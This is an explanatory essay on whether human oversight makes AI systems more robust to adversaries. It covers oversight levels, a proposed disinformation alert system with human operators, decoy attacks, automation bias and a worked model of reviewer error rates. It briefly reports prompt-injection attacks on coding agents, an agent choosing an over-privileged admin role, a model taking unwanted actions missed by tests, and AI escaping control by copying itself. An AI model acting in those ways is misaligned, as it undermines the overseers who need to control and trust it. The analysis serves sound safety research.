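# Does human oversight make AI systems perform better against adversaries?

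## What human oversight, adversarial settings and improvement mean here

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can watch, approve, correct or stop what the system does. Legislators require it for some uses of AI, military researchers have argued for years about it in autonomous weapons, and software companies build it into their products. Its defenders usually appeal to ethics, law or safety. Kosack and Krüger, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, argue that human control also makes an AI system more secure against people who try to manipulate it.

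Anthropic's Claude Code is a programming agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Under the cautious settings described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asks the user for approval before it writes any file or runs any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated checker caught the mismatch. Under the cautious settings, a developer would have had to notice the wrong role in an approval prompt that might have been the fortieth that day.

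An attacker could also have caused the mistake by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. To find out whether the developer at the prompt makes the system harder to attack, and whether the work still gets done, one has to compare the same agent with and without the developer.

### Oversight and its levels

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. A developer overseeing an Asystem's commands, for example, must be able both to read a command and to block it if it uses the wrong cloud role. Gaube and colleagues describe three things an overseer might achieve, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection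 requires the person to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

Writers usually sort human oversight into levels by the person's position relative to a decision loop. Kosack and Krüger take the loop from military usage, where the steps are observe, orient, decide and act.

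- With a person **in the loop**, the system waits for approval before it acts.
- With a person **on the loop**, the system acts unless the person intervenes. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, also call this supervisory control.
- With the person **out of the loop**, nobody can intervene while the system runs.

Kosack and Krüger add a looser arrangement, human-in-command, in which a person decides only when and how to use the system.

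A developer who approves each of an agent's commands is in the loop. One who watches the agent run and can stop it is on the loop, and one who leaves it running unattended overnight is out of the loop. Products mix these levels. In Claude Code's newer "auto mode", an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions, and the tool goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

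Real-time supervision is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, note that the required response may be too fast, as in close-range air defence, that there may be more systems than people can supervise, and that the information may be too complex for anyone to process. An enemy may also cut communications, and so remove the oversight that was meant to help against it. In these cases people can exercise control only in advance, by fixing where, when and how the system may act.

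### Meaningful control and effective control

Building on earlier NATO work by Boardman and Butcher, Boardman and McNeish distinguish two motives for keeping a person involved. *Meaningful* human control concerns ethical and legal obligations. *Effective* human control concerns performance, meaning that the person helps the system do its job. In their field, performance means military effectiveness.

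Human control can be meaningful without being effective. If an officer reviews every proposed target with enough time and information, makes a real choice and answers for it afterwards, the control is meaningful even if the reviews slow the system down and catch no mistakes. Finding out whether it is also effective requires measuring how well the system performs with and without the officer.

*Nominal* control, a failure that diplomats have discussed in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, undermines both. An organisation puts a person into the system mainly to satisfy a policy or to absorb the blame, and the person has too little time, understanding or power to change anything. The NATO work lists six dimensions of control, all matters of degree, that can be used to judge how far an arrangement is from this: freedom to choose among the possible courses of action, some means of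 changing the system's behaviour, time to use it, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An opponent can attack most of these. Forged evidence damages the overseer's understanding of the situation, and a fast attack reduces the time available to intervene.

European law leans towards the first motive. The AI Act's rule on oversight of high-risk systems, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system safely, for instance with a stop button. These powers may also improve results against an opponent, but that is not the article's stated aim. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. This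 is closer to the military sense of "effective", though it leaves out whether the system finishes its work and how fast.

### Three kinds of adversary

In an adversarial setting, an opponent chooses inputs or moves to make the system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, therefore excludes flaws such as plain inaccuracy that cause failures without any attacker. A system that errs on one input in a thousand looks reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. So accuracy on ordinary cases, whether the AI's or its overseer's, is a poor guide to performance under attack.

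The most familiar adversary is an outsider who manipulates the system's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs and sent self-driving vehicles into oncoming lanes. For agents, the main example is prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The outsider can get past the overseer without ever dealing with them, as long as the overseer doesn't notice the manipulation.

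In a contest such as chess, Go or a hacking competition, the opponent openly tries to win, plays by known rules and answers each move. The result is a score, so performance is easy to measure. But a person has to be good at the game to contribute anything, and that skill differs considerably from the skill of checking a stream of routine commands.

The adversary can also be the AI system itself, if it works against its own user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and used internally on a limited basis. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use. A system that takes unwanted actions is not necessarily an adversary. The agent that sought full administrative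 control may have picked that role only because it was sure to work. The word fits better when a system hides what it is doing or works around the person's control.

These differences limit how well a result from one setting applies to another. When the adversary is an outsider, the AI and the person are on the same side, and either may catch what the other misses. When the AI is the adversary, much of what the person knows about its behavior may come from the AI's own reports, and removing the person may leave no defender. A finding that people rarely notice doctored images is therefore weak evidence about whether they would notice an AI agent hiding what it did.

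### What to measure

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the Codex agent with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's Auto-review mode on, the rate was 5.83%.

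*Missed attacks* are those that a checker, human or automatic, lets through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A missed attack can still fail, because the agent may decline to follow the planted instruction or a later safeguard may stop it.

*False alarms* are harmless cases that the checker flags or blocks. When an automatic train watches the track for people, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm may only cause needless braking and a delay. But *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found false alarms more damaging than misses to people's performance and to their trust in automation. It questions whether this holds for easy detection tasks, where people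 can see every object and every mistake for themselves. An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose, so that people stop heeding the warnings.

A checker that blocks everything misses no attacks, but it also stops all legitimate work. A fair comparison therefore also needs *task completion*, the share of legitimate tasks that the system finishes, and the *time* it takes. Oversight can improve one of these figures and worsen another, and a single average can hide the mistakes that matter most. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that in radiology and bail decisions, a person may be worth including even where the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents rare errors with severe consequences.

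### Three baselines

"Better" needs a comparison, and there are three candidates. Let H be the performance of the human alone, A that of the AI alone, and T that of the team, all on the same task and the same measure. Then:

- augmentation = T − H
- synergy = T − max(H, A), the team minus the better of the two
- gain over AI alone = T − A

Vaccaro and colleagues define the first two this way and call a positive value of the third "AI augmentation". For measures where lower is better, such as attack success or time, the sign must be reversed so that a positive number always means an improvement.

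Two results in their paper show how much the choice matters. Both come from a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people saw an AI's prediction for each case and then decided for themselves. One task was to detect fake hotel reviews, and the other was to classify pictures of birds. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent and the last three give differences in percentage points.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy | Gain over AI alone |
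|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 | +17 |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the people and AI together were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A company that employed people to find fake reviews would therefore be right to give them the AI, but one that already ran the AI by itself would lose accuracy by adding people. A study that reported only the 14-point gain would make the team look like a success.

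The second company already has an AI and needs to know whether human oversight would improve it. Gain over AI alone measures this, because it compares the same AI with and without the person. Augmentation measures whether the AI helps the person. Synergy is a stricter test, because the team has to beat both the AI alone and the person alone. If the team in the bird task had scored 78%, oversight would have improved the AI by 5 points, but synergy would still have been −3 because the team would have scored 3 points below the person alone.

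When the AI is at least as good as the person, max(H, A) is A, so synergy equals the gain over AI alone. This is common. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers often build AI systems to outperform human experts, who then oversee them. In such cases, published synergy figures are directly relevant to whether oversight helps, while augmentation figures can be large even when oversight makes the system worse.

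Most experiments don't measure how the AI performs alone, which is the baseline that matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in eleven, came with a measurement of the AI alone.

"AI alone" also needs a precise definition, because modern agents often run with automated safeguards such as classifiers. A trial that replaces the person with a classifier is a useful comparison of two checkers, but it doesn't isolate what the person contributes. Measuring that requires testing the same agent and classifier with and without a person.

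### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. It is the only cognitive bias that Article 14 names, and the law requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it elsewhere, for example by approving a payment because the system marked the invoice as genuine. In an error of omission, the person fails to act when the system raises no alert. Earlier reviews cited in the paper found that the bias is more likely when the output is hard to verify, and that greater accuracy can increase it because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

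An attacker who faces a biased overseer needs to fool only the AI, because the person tends to accept its output. In the extreme case, an overseer who accepts every output makes T equal to A, so review takes time without improving accuracy. Correlated errors are a different problem, in which the person judges independently but happens to miss the same cases as the AI.

However, automation bias alone cannot make a team less accurate than its AI. The people judging hotel reviews would have scored 73% by agreeing with the AI every time. They scored 69%, so they must have overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong.

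## The argument that human control makes an AI system more secure

Kosack and Krüger, of the German Aerospace Center, presented their argument in October 2024 at a NATO symposium on human control in information warfare. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), writing for the same symposium, defend human control on the more usual grounds. They expect defenders to need AI, because people alone cannot match the volume and speed of foreign information operations. But they want people to keep control of decisions to remove posts and ban users, because these decisions involve moral trade-offs and somebody has to answer for a mistake such as silencing a whistleblower.

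Kosack and Krüger put security first and call the assurance of responsibility and morality "more of a by-product". They argue that an AI system that watches for disinformation has weaknesses an adversary can exploit. They think a person can make up for these weaknesses because people are better at putting data in context and keeping up with the news. If the person works only where these abilities matter, the system should become harder to fool without becoming much slower.

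### The alert system

Kosack and Krüger base their case on their design for a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System, adapted from a broader warning system that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021. It would look for organised campaigns while they are still small, so that governments and armed forces have time to respond, for instance by warning the public about a false story before it spreads. Human analysts could not review enough material in time to find campaigns this early.

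Suppose that two weeks before an election, several hundred accounts share a video that falsely accuses a candidate of fraud. The system would handle it in these steps:

1. Detection: fake-news detectors and web crawlers search for suspect articles, images, videos and posts on chosen subjects, such as elections or wars, and tag them. The video gets a tag. At this stage the system ignores whether anyone organised its spread.
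2. Background data: the system collects the usernames, locations and posting times of the accounts that posted or shared the video.
3. Pattern recognition: an AI model compares all this with a predefined pattern of a campaign. The pattern might combine the topic, the closeness of an election, the age of the accounts, how much they interact with each other, and any links to a hostile government.
4. Decision: the system determines whether the case meets enough of the pattern's conditions.
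5. Alert or no alert: if it does, an alert goes to the authorities, who choose their own response outside the system. If it doesn't, the cycle starts again.

A false rumour spread in good faith could get through detection as easily as a planted story. Only pattern recognition separates the two, by looking for signs of intent and organisation.

### Decoy attacks and blind spots

A fully automatic version of this system would be open to decoy attacks, in which an adversary sets off false alerts on purpose. A decoy takes less care to make than a real campaign because it only has to match the pattern the system detects, not persuade people. In the election example, the adversary might have a few hundred new accounts share a clumsy story that nobody believes, and the alert would still go out. After enough false alerts, the authorities would stop responding, and a real campaign could run undisturbed.

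Kosack and Krüger admit that the adversary would have to work out the pattern with little or no inside knowledge of the system, and might fail at first. But some parts of the pattern, such as where the accounts are located or how often they interact, rarely or never change, and generative AI can supply the content. They conclude that decoys would probably cost less than real campaigns, which makes decoys more likely.

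The other weakness is that the system may miss real campaigns because of how its designers trained and adjusted it. They would tune it to the countries, languages and accounts from which they expect attacks, which makes it better at catching those attacks but worse at catching others. Training data also goes out of date. Kosack and Krüger expect a model built on past data to cope better with a long war than with a sudden event, such as a stock market crash or the death of a political leader. An adversary who finds such a blind spot can design every campaign to exploit it.

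### Where the operator works

Kosack and Krüger fully automate detection and the collection of background data, because people are slow at this bulk work. They involve a human operator only in pattern recognition and the decision. During pattern recognition, the operator can shift the system's focus to a neglected region or subject and run the search again, which is meant to address blind spots. At the decision step, the operator alone judges whether a suspected campaign is real or a decoy, and the alert then goes out automatically.

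*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which software picks up signals of coordinated activity, while analysts weigh innocent explanations and choose a proportionate response. Scala's framework is also a concept rather than a working detector, so the agreement shows that people in the field find the design plausible, not that it works.

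Kosack and Krüger's claim that the automatic steps pose no risk to the system's security seems too strong. If the detectors fail to tag a video, the operator has nothing to judge. The operator could redirect the search, but only after suspecting that something is missing. The operator may well also share the designers' assumptions about where to look.

Kosack and Krüger also ask for an unusual operator, one with long experience in international relations and current politics who knows the likely adversaries and the themes they use. The operator must be briefed daily and know exactly what the system does well and badly. The operator also needs enough time to check results, because a hurried operator tends to "rubber-stamp" them. Even without time pressure, automation bias can undo the benefit of human control, especially against decoys, where the operator's job is to disbelieve the system.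 Displaying the system's confidence in each result doesn't solve this, because the confidence figure may itself be misleading. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that letting a person overturn the AI's decision in either direction does not guarantee appropriate control, because the AI's advice influences the person.

Kosack and Krüger did not build the system, which they describe as "still a theoretical concept". They have no detection or false-alarm rates, with or without an operator. The "security-enhancing effect" they attribute to human operators is a prediction that depends on several claims about people and machines.

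### Can the operator recognise a decoy?

The remedy for decoys assumes that an operator can tell a decoy from a real campaign because the decoy is less carefully made. That was reasonable when careful work took a lot of effort. Kosack and Krüger mention generative AI as a way to produce decoys in quantity, but it can also make each one more polished. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which ten participants judged AI-generated and authentic reports on cyber threats to be genuine at comparable rates. The sample was very small, and the test used threat reports rather than propaganda videos, but the result doesn't support the idea that readers can spot a fake from its details.

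Real campaigns can also be careless. *Operation Overload in SEE*, an article by the Southeast European fact-checking network SEE Check, quotes two claims made by Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign active since at least 2023. One was that Ukraine sends dismembered soldiers to Poland as organ donors, and the other was that 69% of the members of parties elected in Germany were involved in paedophile scandals. An operator who dismissed implausible stories as decoys would dismiss these, although researchers who follow the campaign think it tries to influence opinion as well as waste fact-checkers' time. And if an adversary learned that operators ignore crude material, it would have reason to make a real campaign look crude. Operators who ignored such material would therefore have fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

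An operator could check something other than the content, such as whether anyone outside the original network is sharing the story. That is probably a better test than plausibility. But a program can do the same check, so a human operator adds security only where the judgment is hard to write down as a rule.

### Do people update faster than models?

Kosack and Krüger's argument about blind spots in time depends on the claim that people update their knowledge much faster than AI systems do. They write that the system "cannot be enriched with new data on a daily basis", while the operator gets a daily briefing. They call the model's dependence on past data "an insuperable technological condition".

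This is no longer true of systems that search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. With web search on, four of the six answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. Without search, the models scored 51–61%. The best systems lost 11–13% when they had to answer without multiple-choice options. Even so, an operator who gets a briefing every morning may know less about the afternoon's events than a chatbot with web search does.

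Live search can fix outdated knowledge and still leave the regional blind spots that Kosack and Krüger describe. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, against 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches led them to English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages, failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors.

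Search may also give an adversary a way to manipulate the system. Suzgun and colleagues added false details to some of the questions, of the kind a user might misremember. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. These results matter more for an alert system than the high scores do, because disinformation consists largely of false premises. Scala warns that campaigns may target the sources AI systems use for their answers, as well as human readers.

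Tests with claims that are actually circulating give mixed results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. It attributes the rise to a trade-off that came with real-time search. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the figure for eleven tools in January 2026 was still above 28%. But *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a more favourable test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and they avoided repeating them better than search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These tests used different tools and claims, so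 they don't show a trend.

If people still have an advantage, it is in judging which sources deserve trust. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gives this some support. It found that models needed material someone had selected for them to reliably check claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, even when they could search the web. Most of the claims were old, so the study doesn't show how models would do on breaking news. Selecting sources is a useful form of human control, but a person does it in advance, when setting up the system, while the operator Kosack and Krüger describe steps in during each run.

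### Decoys aimed at people

Even an operator who can recognise every decoy has to spend time on each. A campaign known as Operation Overload tried to exploit this limit in human fact-checkers. According to *Operation Overload* (2024), the first in a series of reports by the Finnish organisation CheckFirst, the campaign flooded more than 800 organisations, many of them media outlets, with emails and social media mentions asking them to verify fabricated videos, screenshots and graffiti. CheckFirst concluded that the campaign aimed to divert journalists' resources, or to get fact-checkers to spread the stories by debunking them. In the third report, also titled *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech counted over 700 targeted emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024, with growing use of AI-generated material.

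The campaign is still running. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) documented 141 videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026 that very probably belong to it. The videos made false accusations, including of murder and corruption, against 53 politicians.

Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe learned to cope with a campaign of decoy emails. Staff at the Croatian organisation Faktograf took the first emails for genuine enquiries. Then fact-checkers began to warn each other and learned to recognise the messages by their stock phrases, attached photos and many links. SEE Check reports that the campaign continues but no longer overloads them. This gives some support to the idea that people adapt to decoys, but the evidence comes from the accounts of a few newsrooms, and the messages were easy to recognise because they were so alike.

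Attackers also use decoys to teach people to ignore a type of message. Vesna Radojević, of the Serbian fact-checker Raskrikavanje, worries that people who receive harmless emails for months might eventually click on a link that installs spyware. An operator who has dismissed fifty decoys could dismiss a real campaign too.

Kosack and Krüger's operator would have one protection that these newsrooms lacked. The alert system groups posts into suspected campaigns before the operator sees them, so the adversary would have to stage many separate campaigns rather than just send many messages. Whether this protection is enough depends on how many alerts arrive and how fast the operator can judge them.

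Flooding is only one way to exploit the person's role. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that oversight itself gives attackers a new target, so organisations need to secure it along with the AI.

### Are people too slow?

Kosack and Krüger take their list of the purposes of human control from the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who is much more doubtful about its benefits. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), she argues that some systems work better without a person, such as ship defences that must respond at superhuman speed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a similar case, the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but has so little time that some critics consider the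 person out of the loop.

Disinformation usually leaves more time. After a man stabbed shoppers in Sydney in April 2024, social media users falsely named a student as the attacker. Van Diggelen and colleagues recount that the online attacks on the student lasted about 14 hours and that his name drew 72,000 mentions, some of them from people trying to correct the mistake. An operator who took half an hour to judge this case would have left most of the 14 hours for a response. An operator who only worked office hours might have missed it altogether. (The attack happened on a Saturday.)

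The margin would be smaller against a capable AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, says such an agent could copy itself across computers in far less time than the hours, days or weeks an investigation takes. It proposes that AI screen the data first and that people judge only the anomalies it flags, much as in Kosack and Krüger's system, but grants that no method fully removes the gap in speed.

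People can also exercise control beforehand. Davidovic describes Aegis, a naval weapon system that can track and engage over 100 targets at once. The ship's commander picks "doctrines" for it, which can let it act alone against one kind of threat and require approval against another. This answers the objection that fast systems must escape human control. But it supports the security argument less, because a commander who sets the rules in advance can't recognise a decoy that appears later. If the rules let the system act alone against a certain threat, an adversary could trigger it with a good imitation of that threat.

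### A substitute for engineering

Some critics worry mainly that designers will do less to secure the AI itself once it has a human operator. Stuart Nelson's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), written for Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, accepts human oversight as a necessary but temporary safeguard. Nelson argues that people cannot catch problems they cannot see, so the AI itself must withstand spoofing and corrupted data, and its makers must test it under realistic conditions.

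DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on qualifies. The phrase also draws attention to the operator and away from the design. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. No adversary was involved, but after a successful attack an organisation could similarly blame and replace the operator while leaving the weakness in place.

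This criticism applies only partly to Kosack and Krüger. Besides an operator, they ask for technical measures against decoys and for balanced training data, and their demanding list of qualifications supplies the standard that DiNapoli finds missing. DiNapoli also wants to keep human control, but he would build it in at several stages, including development and testing, and judge the whole system of people and machines.

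Davidovic's further objection is harder to answer. Developers test a weapon system together with its operators, and when the operators wrongly distrust the AI, the developers change the display or the training until they trust it. She imagines a targeting system whose testers hesitate whenever a target stands next to something that looks like a school bus. If removing the distracting information leads the testers to rely on the AI, and the AI is right in the tests, the results improve, but the operator becomes less independent of the AI. This could help an adversary, since the removed detail might be the one that would have revealed an attack. The operator would then tend to miss the same attacks as the AI.

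Davidovic holds that whether a system works better with a person is an empirical question, to be settled separately for each system. Scala outlines an inexpensive first step, a tabletop exercise that assesses how well analysts make decisions about a suspected campaign. To test Kosack and Krüger's claim, the exercise would have to include decoys as well as real campaigns, and the automatic system would have to judge the same cases without the analysts.

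## A simple model of when a human check helps and when it hurts

A comparison like that would show what share of attacks the automatic system misses, what share of those the analysts catch, and how often the analysts stop something legitimate. A worked example shows how these rates combine and why the same reviewer can improve one system and make another worse. Its numbers are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

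### Veto-only review

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, such as commands and file changes. Of these, 100 are harmful actions caused by an attacker, and the other 9,900 are harmless. An automatic filter stops 90 of the harmful actions and misses 10. Assume for now that it never blocks a harmless one.

Now add a person who examines everything the filter lets through. Under veto-only review, this person can stop an action but cannot release one that the filter has blocked. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 10 missed actions leaves 4. In symbols:

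- N is the number of actions (10,000)
- p is the share of actions that are harmful (1%)
- m is the share of harmful actions that the filter misses (10%)
- c is the share of those misses that the reviewer catches (60%)

The filter alone lets pNm harmful actions through. With the reviewer, pNm(1 − c) get through, so the reviewer prevents pNmc harms, which is 6 here. This number can't be negative, so a reviewer who can only veto actions never adds harm, provided the filter stays as good as it was. Some critics fear that developers will neglect the filter because a person checks its output. If the filter came to miss 25% of harmful actions, the same reviewer would let 10 through, as many as the original filter did alone.

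### Correlated errors

The reviewer's 60% catch rate applies only to harmful actions that the filter missed. An attack that passes the filter because it resembles routine activity may fool the reviewer too. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the filter's misses, 9 harmful actions remain.

Testing the reviewer separately would not reveal this problem. A reviewer with correlated errors could still catch 60 of the 100 harmful actions: 59 of the 90 that the filter stops anyway, and 1 of the 10 that it misses. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula that makes the dependence explicit. Let u be the reviewer's miss rate on all harmful actions (40%) and ρ the correlation between the reviewer's misses and the filter's. Then

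share that both miss = m·u + ρ·√(m(1 − m)·u(1 − u))

With ρ = 0, 4% of harmful actions get past both the filter and the reviewer. A correlation of about 0.34 raises this to 9%, and at about 0.41 the reviewer catches nothing that the filter missed. So a correlation that sounds moderate can remove nearly all the benefit of review. Guo and colleagues also derive a threshold above which no method of weighing two judges' answers by confidence beats the better judge alone. The simple version of that threshold holds only when both judges are barely better than guessing, so it is of little use for a filter that catches 90%.

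There is some reason to hope that a person shares fewer errors with a machine than a second machine would. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image classifiers label the same noisy pictures. They estimated a correlation of around 0.4 between a person and a classifier, against 0.65–0.75 between two classifiers. (These are correlations in underlying confidence, so they can't go straight into the formula above.)

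The evidence from forecasting is less encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Of several prompts meant to make the models think differently from people, only one made the correlation negative, and only on one of the two datasets.

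Byun and Wilder also show why this matters to someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, some way of using the AI is guaranteed to beat the person's own judgment. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, or the person unreliable enough, to make up for the correlation. In both cases, the guarantee is of an improvement over the person alone, not over the AI alone.

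### What wrong vetoes cost

A reviewer also stops some legitimate work. If f, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly vetoes, is 2%, the agent loses 198 of its 9,900 harmless actions. Let L be the cost of one harm, counted in wrong vetoes. Review pays if

L > f(1 − p) / (pmc)

With independent errors, the reviewer prevents 6 harms but makes 198 wrong vetoes, so it is worth having only if one harm is more than 33 times as bad as a wrong veto. With correlated errors, it makes the same 198 wrong vetoes but prevents only one harm, so that harm must be more than 198 times as bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) counts letting through an action of the most dangerous kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the reviewer would be worth having only if the errors were independent.

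This leaves out the reviewer's time. Someone has to read 9,910 actions to prevent those 6 harms, which is about 1,650 readings for each.

If accuracy were the only measure, neither reviewer would be worth adding. The filter alone makes 10 errors, and adding the better reviewer raises the total to 202, because accuracy counts a wrong veto the same as a successful attack (L = 1). At these rates, review would raise accuracy only if more than a quarter of all actions were harmful. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a rule that raises the alarm if either the person or the AI does, which is how veto-only review works. Assuming that both are better than chance and that their errors are independent, the paper finds that the rule may be more accurate than the AI alone when the condition being detected is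 common.

### Giving the reviewer final say

A reviewer with final say can also release what the filter has blocked. Suppose the reviewer wrongly releases 20% of the 90 harmful actions that the filter stopped. That adds 18 harms to the 4 that got past both the filter and the reviewer, for a total of 22, compared with 10 for the filter alone.

The reviewer in this example is no worse than before at spotting what the filter missed. The damage comes from the numbers on each side: the filter stops nine harmful actions for every one it misses, so there are nine times as many chances to release a harm as to catch one. If r is the share of correctly blocked actions that the reviewer releases, final say reduces harm only when

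r < mc / (1 − m)

When the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions the filter misses (c), the check helps only if the reviewer releases less than 6.7% of those the filter blocks (r). With correlated errors, r must stay below 1.1%. A better filter lowers the limit on r. If the filter stopped 99 of the 100 harmful actions, r would have to stay below 0.6% even with c at 60%.

In Kosack and Krüger's remedy for decoy attacks, the operator has this riskier power, because dismissing a suspected campaign as a decoy has the same effect as releasing a blocked action. The remedy therefore works only if the operator very rarely dismisses a real campaign.

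Real filters also block harmless actions, which a reviewer can release. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless actions, or 495, and the reviewer releases 80% of them. The agent regains 396 legitimate actions, but the reviewer also lets through the 18 harms. The power to release is therefore worth having only if a harm is less than 22 times as bad as a lost action. The veto is worth having only if a harm is more than about 31 times as bad, slightly lower than the earlier figure of 33 because fewer harmless actions now reach the reviewer. Between 22 and 31, neither power is worth having, and the filter does better alone. If the filter blocked many more harmless actions, the reviewer could release more of them, and both powers could then be worth having.

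Campagner and colleagues consider a person working with a more accurate AI, where their shared answer is the final decision whenever the two agree. They prove that the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. The result again assumes that all errors are equally bad.

They tested the idea on seven clinical datasets, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. In three, the doctors and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors were wrong more often than right when they overrode it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. With the AI's help they scored 77%, while the AI alone scored 80%.

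By Campagner and colleagues' counts, doctors in all four failures who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84% of the time. The doctors seem to have lost accuracy because they also kept many wrong answers when the AI was right. The researchers instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

### A reviewer who can examine a tenth of the cases

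Few organisations can pay someone to read 9,910 actions. In the earlier case of veto-only review with independent errors, a reviewer might have time for only a tenth of them, or 991. If these are chosen at random, on average they include one of the filter's 10 misses, and 9.4 harms remain. The reviewer still makes 33 wrong vetoes for each harm prevented.

The system can do better if the filter sends the reviewer only its least certain cases. If 8 of the filter's 10 misses are among them, the reviewer catches 4.8 on average and 5.2 harms remain. This gives most of the benefit of full review for a tenth of the work, and wrong vetoes fall to about 4 per prevented harm. In general, pNm(1 − sc) harms remain, where s is the share of the filter's misses that reach the reviewer. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good on these uncertain cases as on the rest, which may be optimistic if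 people also find them hard.

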